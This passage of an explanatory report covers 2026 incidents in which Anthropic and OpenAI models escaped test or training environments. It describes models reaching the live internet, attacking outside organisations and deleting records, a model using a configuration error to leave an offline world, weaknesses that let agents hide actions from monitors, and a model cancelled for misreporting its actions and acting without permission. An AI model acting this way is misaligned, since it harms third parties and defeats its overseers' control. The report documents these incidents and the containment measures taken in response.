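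In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour fits what people intend), but it has since revised that view. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck in the original incident, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection, and says it should have been more careful about inferring what Claude believed from what it wrote.

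Both explanations can be right. Anthropic still thinks that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Verifying the permission scope would have protected the organisations whatever the model's faults, but it wouldn't help in a test that needs the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Newer models do somewhat better. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by leaving the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

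### The changes Anthropic announced in August

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. By 31 August it had resumed both internal and external ones under new rules, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to the following practices:

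1. The test environment has no internet access by default, and the testers verify this before every evaluation.
2. The model first tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
3. The testers confirm that the exercise has a solution, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere.
4. The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed.
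5. A monitor watches the run, ends it if the model leaves the permitted area, and alerts a person.

Anthropic also tells testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

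For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an action before it runs if the model seems to be escaping or has unexpectedly reached the internet. The company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most had restarted by the end of August, but some were still waiting for manual review.

When Anthropic tested its monitors on the past incidents, the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic had anticipated this problem in Claude Code's auto mode, which hides Claude's explanations from the classifier. But auto mode would have stopped only two of the three main incidents, so hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem either.

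Anthropic says its effort to move 150 engineers to security work began in the spring, though ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as part of the company's response. The engineers were reducing standing access to customer data and blocking outgoing traffic from Anthropic's own computing clusters while models without their usual safeguards ran on another company's machines. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

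### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI interrupted its work several times during the summer. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

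OpenAI also took its frontier training offline. It built what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web in which models can practise browsing without accessing live sites. On 20 September a model used a configuration error to get out of the offline world and gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and internal use that involved tools.

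OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after pausing them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of agents running on OpenAI's strongest cyber models attacked its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before restarting. It also reported flaws to the affected software's maintainers, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites rely on.

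OpenAI says that the agents found no route to the internet they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A persistent model might still manage to exploit a difficult route, or do damage before anyone responds to the monitors' alert.

| Work that stopped | What changed when it resumed |
|---|---|
| Staff use of OpenAI's long-running model | Limited access, with monitoring of whole sessions |
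| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | No internet by default, and a check before each evaluation |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | A classifier that can block escapes; some environments still paused in late August |
| OpenAI's frontier training and internal use, 20 September to 1 October | Stronger containment and continuous attacks by OpenAI's own agents |

According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI will keep frontier model training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't said what improvements would be enough. It also didn't specify the improvements needed when it promised to remove its "Elevated Risk" labels.

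OpenAI's agents are supposed to work on live websites, which change, fail and contain text from real attackers. A drawback of offline training is that a model first runs under these conditions when staff or customers use it. OpenAI says UK AISI left the internet on in its test to make conditions closer to those of a real attack. OpenAI's current choice to train offline still seems right, since companies can give a trained model live access gradually and under monitoring. But that choice makes it more important to review the step from training to staff use. OpenAI said in November that a model must pass a safety review before each such step.

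### What outsiders have confirmed

Most of these details come from the companies themselves. News stories about Anthropic's July disclosure, such as Fortune's (2026), relied on Anthropic's own post, so they don't confirm it independently. Companies' accounts can also change. In July, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data, and only later mentioned that the model had deleted records.

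The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would have caught it. The criticism is fair for the spring. The January incident went unnoticed for even longer, until August. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious as these four. That is reassuring, though Anthropic did the search itself and used Claude for part of it.

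OpenAI's incidents have had more outside scrutiny. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published a review of the Hugging Face breach. In October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

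METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. It will have access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who will be allowed to share confidential information. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 record, so others can check its interpretation of the most worrying case.

### A safety case before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to produce documentation before deployment, at the point where they decide whether to continue a frontier training run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case.

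For a training run with tools, the main claim might be that the model can't harm anyone outside the company. Three smaller claims could support it: the environment has no route to the internet, monitors would notice an attempt to find one, and someone could stop the run in time. Each needs its own evidence, such as a connection test, a replay of past incidents and a timed shutdown drill. To write such a case for their exercises, Anthropic and Irregular would have needed evidence for the first claim, and they had none. The argument holds only for its stated context, so a team would have to revise it before giving the model live web access.

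OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI companies can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they improve. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. By 23 October, OpenAI was describing attacks by its own agents as part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI has therefore begun using safety cases itself, but the wider requirement is still a proposal.

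Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts the guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would put the industry far ahead of where it is now. The main weakness, as with the Preparedness Framework, is that the company judges its own argument. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether the protections suffice, and that a board committee may oversee them.

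OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests showed that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. It also sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) summarises a broader proposal that OpenAI's leaders made around the start of December. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to cross a set capability threshold. OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce this. It would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Connecting a model to the internet does not change its perplexity, so a threshold of this kind could prompt a review of a better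 model but would not prompt one for a new permission given to an existing model.
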